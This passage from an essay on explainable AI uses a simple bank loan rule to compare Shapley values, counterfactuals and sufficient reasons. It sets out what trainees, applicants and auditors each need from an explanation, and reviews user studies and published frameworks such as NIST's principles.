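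Explanations of a model's internal parts need the same kind of test. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 internal features of a language model, then adjusted each feature to see how the output changed. The scores gave some indication of which features mattered, with correlations of about 0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups, but did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. An auditor who trusted them might identify a feature that matters but mistake the direction of its effect.

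### Which purposes need a faithful explanation

People can check a single answer using an explanation that doesn't match what the machine did, because a valid proof establishes its theorem however the machine found the answer. They can also learn about lending or nutrition from such an explanation, as long as what it says about the subject is true.

The trainee who wants to predict the model's decisions needs an explanation that matches its behaviour. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people were much worse at predicting an AI's labels when its heatmaps were only 70% correct. But the trainee doesn't need to know how the model works inside. If a simple rule gives the same results as the model on the kinds of applications he will see, he can use it even if the model reaches those results differently.

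An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know which inputs the model uses, and the explanation must not leave out the one he is worried about. A rule that matches the model's decisions isn't enough, because a rule based on race might match the decisions of a model that ignores race, and a rule based on debts might match those of a model that uses postcodes. It would be safer for him to change the postcodes in real files and run the model again than to depend on the bank's explanation. This would show whether the model uses the postcode directly, but not whether it uses something closely related, such as the applicant's branch. To find that out, he would have to vary the related facts too and compare how the bank treats different groups.

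Holding the bank to account for refusing the applicant also requires a faithful explanation. An invented reason may bind the bank in later cases, but it doesn't tell her why the bank refused her. She can't rerun the model to find out, so the law has to give that power to someone able to use it.

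## What an explanation must contain for each purpose

Suppose the bank adopts a simpler policy. It approves applicants who have a sufficient income (A) and also have either a clean credit record (B) or a guarantor (C), someone who promises to repay the loan if they can't. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the rule is

$$f(A,B,C) = A \wedge (B \vee C)$$

where *f* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The applicant earns enough, but she has missed repayments in the past and has no guarantor. A is therefore 1, B and C are 0, and the bank refuses her. With a rule this short, anyone can work out each kind of explanation by hand and see what it leaves out.

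### Scores for each input

The best-known feature attributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine learning the facts about the applicant one at a time and noting how much each one changes her chance of approval. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the formula for the score of input *i*:

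$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all inputs, and *S* is a set of facts already known. *v*(*S*) is the average output for everyone who shares those facts. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those facts come before *i*.

Assume that each input is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others. Three of the eight possible applicants qualify, so the chance of approval starts at 3/8. It ends at 0, by one of six routes:

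| Order of the facts | Sufficient income | No clean record | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +3/8 | −2/8 | −4/8 |
| A, C, B | +3/8 | −4/8 | −2/8 |
| B, A, C | +2/8 | −1/8 | −4/8 |
| B, C, A | 0 | −1/8 | −2/8 |
| C, A, B | +2/8 | −4/8 | −1/8 |
| C, B, A | 0 | −2/8 | −1/8 |
| Average | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |

The averages add up to −3/8, the total fall in her chance of approval. She can see from them that her income helped and that the other two facts hurt her equally, but not whether she has to change one of those two or both. At a stricter bank that requires all three conditions, her scores would be +1/24, −2/24 and −2/24, which have the same signs and the same ranking.

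The scores also depend on the other applicants. Suppose half of them have a sufficient income, nine in ten have a clean record and one in ten has a guarantor. Under the same rule, the applicant's scores become +0.235 for her income, −0.645 for her record and −0.045 for the missing guarantor. She might conclude that a guarantor would hardly help, even though having one would get her the loan.

Exact scores also take a lot of computation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the calculation covers every possible set of inputs. The number of sets grows from eight with three inputs to more than a billion with 30, so tools such as SHAP usually estimate the scores.

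### Changes and guarantees

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation so that everything except the changed inputs stays the same. For yes-or-no inputs, let *a* be the applicant's file. A counterfactual is then a set of inputs *Y*, with none to spare, for which

$$\exists x:\; x_{N \setminus Y} = a_{N \setminus Y} \;\text{ and }\; f(x) \neq f(a)$$

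In words, some file *x* that differs from hers only in *Y* gets the opposite decision. Her two counterfactuals are "a clean record" and "a guarantor".

A sufficient reason is a set of facts *X*, again with none to spare, that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are:

$$\forall x:\; x_X = a_X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(a)$$

The only sufficient reason for the bank's refusal is that she has neither a clean record nor a guarantor. The bank would refuse anyone in that position, whatever they earned.

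Each kind of explanation can be derived from a complete list of the other. To reverse a decision, a change has to break every sufficient reason for it. Here there is only one sufficient reason, and either change is enough to break it.

There are two sufficient reasons for refusing an applicant whose income is also too low: his income, and the fact that he has neither a clean record nor a guarantor. If the bank tells him only that his income is too low, the reason is true and sufficient, but the bank will refuse him again even if he finds a better-paid job. He needs either all the sufficient reasons or a counterfactual that combines a higher income with a clean record or a guarantor.

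Létoffé and colleagues call an input irrelevant to a decision if it appears in none of the sufficient reasons. By this definition the applicant's income is irrelevant to her refusal, yet its Shapley value is +5/24. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) treats such scores as a fault. That seems too harsh here, because the score correctly shows that her income improved her chances before the other facts were known.

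In another example from Létoffé and colleagues, the scores are harder to defend. A model has two inputs and outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, it outputs 3/2 or −1/2, depending on the second. If both inputs are 1, only a change to the first can alter the output, but the first input scores 0 and the second scores 1/4. Learning the first input raises the expected output by 1/4 if the second is still unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if the second is already known, so the effects cancel out.

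Létoffé and colleagues propose basing the scores on the logical definition instead. In the simplest version, a set of facts is worth 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. The applicant's income then scores 0, and the missing record and guarantor score 1/2 each. This removes the anomaly, but she would get the same scores from the stricter bank that requires all three conditions, so she can't tell from them that one change is enough.

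### What recalculating the decision can show

None of these explanations gives the bank's reasons for considering guarantors or past repayments. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes what a decision-maker's belief depends on, which may not reflect reality. In their example, someone trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. If a bank used star signs, "you would have been approved if you were a Capricorn" would be an accurate counterfactual.

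The auditor can recalculate the decision as 1 ∧ (0 ∨ 0) = 0 and confirm that the bank followed its rule. The calculation doesn't show that the applicant would have defaulted or that the rule is good.

The sufficient reason saves him some work, because he only has to confirm the missed repayments and the lack of a guarantor and can ignore her payslips. But he needs the rule to know that these two facts determine the decision. If he had only an opaque model with 30 yes-or-no inputs, he might have to test every combination of the other 28 inputs, more than 268 million.

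### Contents for each purpose

The trainee can't learn the policy from this one refusal. If he hears only that the applicant had neither a clean record nor a guarantor, he may conclude that anyone with either gets a loan. He would then be wrong about three of the eight possible kinds of applicant, all of whom earn too little. He needs the general rule, and four contrasting cases would show him how it works:

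- sufficient income only: refused
- sufficient income and a clean record: approved
- sufficient income and a guarantor: approved
- a clean record and a guarantor, but too little income: refused

If he knows that none of the three conditions ever counts against anyone, he can also work out the other four cases from these. He still has to learn the limits of the rule, such as how long a missed repayment counts and whether someone deep in debt can be a guarantor. Knowing the reason for the rule helps him work out these limits. A guarantor is there to pay if the borrower can't, so a guarantor with no money would be no use.

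The applicant needs the parts of a justification identified earlier, from the facts about her to a way to contest the decision. The bank should also give her both counterfactuals, because she may be able to find a guarantor this week, while her missed repayments could stay on her record for years.

She also gains from having the sufficient reason in writing. Darwiche and Hirth prove in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) that two decisions with the same sufficient reason must be the same. If the bank has approved anyone who had neither a clean record nor a guarantor, what it told her is false. Giving her a sufficient reason therefore commits the bank in the way Schauer described. The statement "we would have approved you with a guarantor" commits it to much less, since it applies only to people who are otherwise just like her.

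An auditor looking for unfairness may want every sufficient reason, even for a decision that was fair. In an example from Darwiche and Hirth, a college admits Susan, who passed the entrance exam, has good grades and comes from a rich town. The exam and her grades are enough to get her in, so the town made no difference to her admission. But the full list of reasons also includes "passed the exam and comes from a rich town", which reveals that the college would admit someone with worse grades because of where they live.

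To check an ordinary decision, an auditor needs the inputs, evidence that they are true, and a test he can run himself. If no such test exists, as with a forecast that a borrower will default, he needs a record of how reliable similar forecasts have been.

| Purpose | What the explanation must contain | What it can usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to judge applications | The general rule and the reason for it, contrasting cases, limits | How a machine computed any one decision |
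| Accepting or contesting a decision | The facts used, the standard and its defence, who answers for it, how to appeal | Parts of the policy that did not affect the decision |
| Checking a decision | The inputs with evidence, and a test the reader can carry out or a reliability record | Why the bank chose the policy |

### Where the purposes conflict

A letter has to be short if the applicant is going to read it, but a short letter may omit what she needs. American lenders have to give their principal reasons for refusing credit, but according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), the law doesn't clearly define a principal reason. That leaves lenders some freedom to choose which reasons to give.

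A complete explanation doesn't always take more space. Suppose a policy has three requirements and four ways to meet each. Someone who meets none could reverse the decision in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways, each combining three changes. Listing all these counterfactuals would take pages, while the policy itself would fit in three lines. Completeness and brevity conflict much more for an opaque model, which may have no short rule to print.

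Openness can also make a policy easier to cheat. If the bank announces that a guarantor is enough, brokers might sell the signatures of people who couldn't repay anything. The bank would do better to check that guarantors have money than to keep the rule secret. Cheating is easiest when a rule relies on something that has little to do with repayment, such as the time of day someone applies, and such a rule would be hard to justify even if it were secret. Secrecy is more reasonable for fraud checks, because people who knew exactly what triggers them could avoid it. A regulator can still inspect the checks in confidence.

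Trade secrets are harder to protect. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) warn that several explanations together can expose a system even when no single one does. In the loan example, four customers who compared their letters could work out the whole rule from the same four cases that teach it to the trainee. A bank with a complicated model has more to keep secret, but it can't expect applicants to plan around a rule they can't learn.

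The bank may also prefer a convincing explanation to an informative one, because an explanation that helps people find bad decisions will sometimes embarrass whoever gives it. "We want to protect you from debts you can't afford" might reassure the applicant, but she could do nothing with it. "You were two days late with a £15 payment in 2021" might make the refusal look harsh, but it would let her dispute the record or argue that the rule is too strict.

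### Layers and conversations

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that several explanations be combined in one object, so that each reader can take what they need. One layer traces what happened inside the system, another connects the inputs to the output in terms people understand, and a third gives evidence that the system behaves properly in general. The bank could put the refusal, the sufficient reason and the two counterfactuals on the first page, follow them with the policy and its defence, and keep the technical record for the regulator.

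Layered explanations deal well with the conflict between brevity and completeness, and giving the regulator separate access eases the conflict over secrecy. But people may stop at the first page. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, fewer people opened all the documents when they had a written explanation.

In a conversation, the applicant can ask something the letter's author never thought of, such as whether her sister could be the guarantor. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no explainable system that could both answer questions and ask them. Chatbots can now do both easily, but the bank has to take responsibility for what they tell her.

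*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested conversational explanations on loan decisions. Each of 306 people judged ten applications, saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. One group got no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, counterfactuals and the path through a decision tree. The other groups got these explanations from a scripted chatbot, a version of that chatbot meant to help people weigh the decision themselves, or a language model.

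| Source of explanations | Final answers right | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 57% | 35% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% | 34 |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 23% | 60% | 52 |
| Chatbot for weighing the decision | 64% | 26% | 52% | 45 |
| Language model | 63% | 11% | 48% | 62 |

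The differences in final accuracy could be due to chance. Explanations made people much more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong, and the language model had the strongest effect. Its users were also worse at understanding which inputs mattered. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. People who simply followed the AI would have been right 70% of the time, so relying on it more was not foolish in itself. But even a full set of explanations, available on request, did not help people see which advice was wrong.

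### Evidence for and against each option

In all these designs the machine gives an answer and then supports it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares such a machine to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants machines to be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI. In his example, a program for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three and lets the doctor examine the evidence on each. The lesion's colour and occasional bleeding are evidence for one cancer, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness are evidence against it.

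Miller asked an audience of over 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, and all but three chose Prudence. That shows little about which friend would improve their decisions. He recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people rarely make and have time to think about. It wouldn't suit the bank's routine applications, where the policy already determines the answer, but it could help with an unusual business that the policy leaves to the officer's judgment.

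One way to measure evidence is by its weight. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, define the weight of a fact *x* for a hypothesis *h* as

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 10% of borrowers default. Missed repayments are three times as common among those who default as among those who repay, and a sufficient income is two thirds as common. Using natural logarithms, the weights for default are +1.10 and −0.41. If the two facts are otherwise unrelated, together they double the odds of default from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a risk of about 18%. The officer can see what counts on each side and that neither fact settles the question.

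Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|
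| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% |

The group that saw evidence on every price also gave slightly more accurate probabilities and took no longer. But the model was wrong about half the houses, which favours any design that makes people rely on it less. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, the advantage of showing evidence would disappear once the model was right about three quarters of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, they would wrongly agree or disagree with it in about 27% of cases after seeing evidence on every price, and in about 23% after seeing a prediction.

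The evidence can also mislead. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone chose that price. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. Showing several options can't fix the problem if the model is wrong about what supports each one.

In a later experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who saw only a recommendation, and they took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9. But they demanded about as much evidence before saying yes as people with no AI, while those who saw recommendations demanded less.

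Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, because two groups can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Whether it does harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The unaided participants were very reluctant to say yes, so a lower threshold wasn't necessarily worse. But a bank that loses far more on a default than on a missed customer would want to know if its software was making officers more willing to approve loans.

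Evaluative AI could also help people contest decisions made about them. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes arranging facts and options in a network of weighted arguments that support or attack one another. People could then challenge a particular fact or weight and see how the ranking of options changes. An applicant could argue, for example, that the bank gives too much weight to an old missed payment. The paper reports no experiment, and Yin and colleagues don't yet know whether small changes in the weights could overturn the ranking.

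### A test for each purpose

Many studies test explanations with questionnaires. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review in which the questions were mainly about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Answers to such questions don't show whether a person learned the policy, contested a bad decision or caught a mistake.

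In a test of learning, the trainee works without the explanation. The test should include applications for which a tempting but incorrect rule gives the wrong answer, such as one from someone with a clean record and a guarantor but too little income. If the trainee is supposed to predict a model's output, the test should also include cases the model gets wrong.

To test explanations meant for justification, researchers could plant errors in some of the letters, such as someone else's missed payment. They could count how many people notice, how many of those get the decision corrected, and how many people waste time appealing against correct refusals. An auditor can test whether a stated reason is sufficient for refusal by searching the bank's files for anyone who was approved even though that reason applied to them. These tests can't establish that the bank's policy is acceptable. People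 have to settle that by argument, using evidence about whom the policy affects.

A test of whether explanations help people check answers needs both right and wrong answers, each with the most convincing explanation the system can produce. Researchers should record how often people accept each kind of answer and how long they take, then compare the results with those of people who see only the answer and people who solve the problem alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, points out that measures of how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer don't show whether they were right to do so. It also found that few studies track how reliance changes over time, a gap that matters for an auditor who will use the same system for years.

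### Comparison with published frameworks

NIST's report sets out four principles for explainable systems. A system should give evidence or reasons for its output. Its explanations should be understandable to the people who receive them. They should also correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. The second principle allows for readers with different purposes, and the fourth supplies part of what a reliability record needs.

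The third principle requires more than some readers need, since the auditor can check a refusal without knowing how the bank's model reached it. The four principles together are not enough for justification, because a bank that refused everyone except Capricorns could satisfy all of them by stating that rule clearly. NIST treats fairness and accountability as separate properties of a trustworthy system, so a designer who works only from these principles could leave out the defence of the rule and the way to appeal.

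Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, come closer to dividing explanations by purpose. They ask whether an explanation comes from the process that made the decision, whether it covers only the decision or also how the model was learned from its training data, and whether it is meant to justify particular decisions or to teach. They also distinguish explanations that identify which inputs mattered, such as Shapley values, from those that show how the system used them, such as rules.

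Sheh and Monteath's question about training data adds to the auditor's list. If he finds one wrong refusal, the training data that caused it may help him find where else the model will make the same mistake. Their advice on ordinary users is more doubtful. For something like a service robot, they think a plausible explanation that the user will accept may be better than the true one. This might be harmless if the robot took a long way round a building, but not if a bank has refused someone a loan. For legal compliance, they too require the true reason.

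Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, start from what the recipient will do with the explanation. Besides explanations of why something happened and why something else didn't, they want explanations of how to change the system so that it gives a better result from the same information. The applicant's counterfactuals tell her only what she would have to change about herself to meet the bank's rule. A regulator or campaigner might ask instead which change to the rule would have got her approved, such as accepting two years of on-time rent payments instead of a clean credit record, and how many more defaults the bank should then expect.
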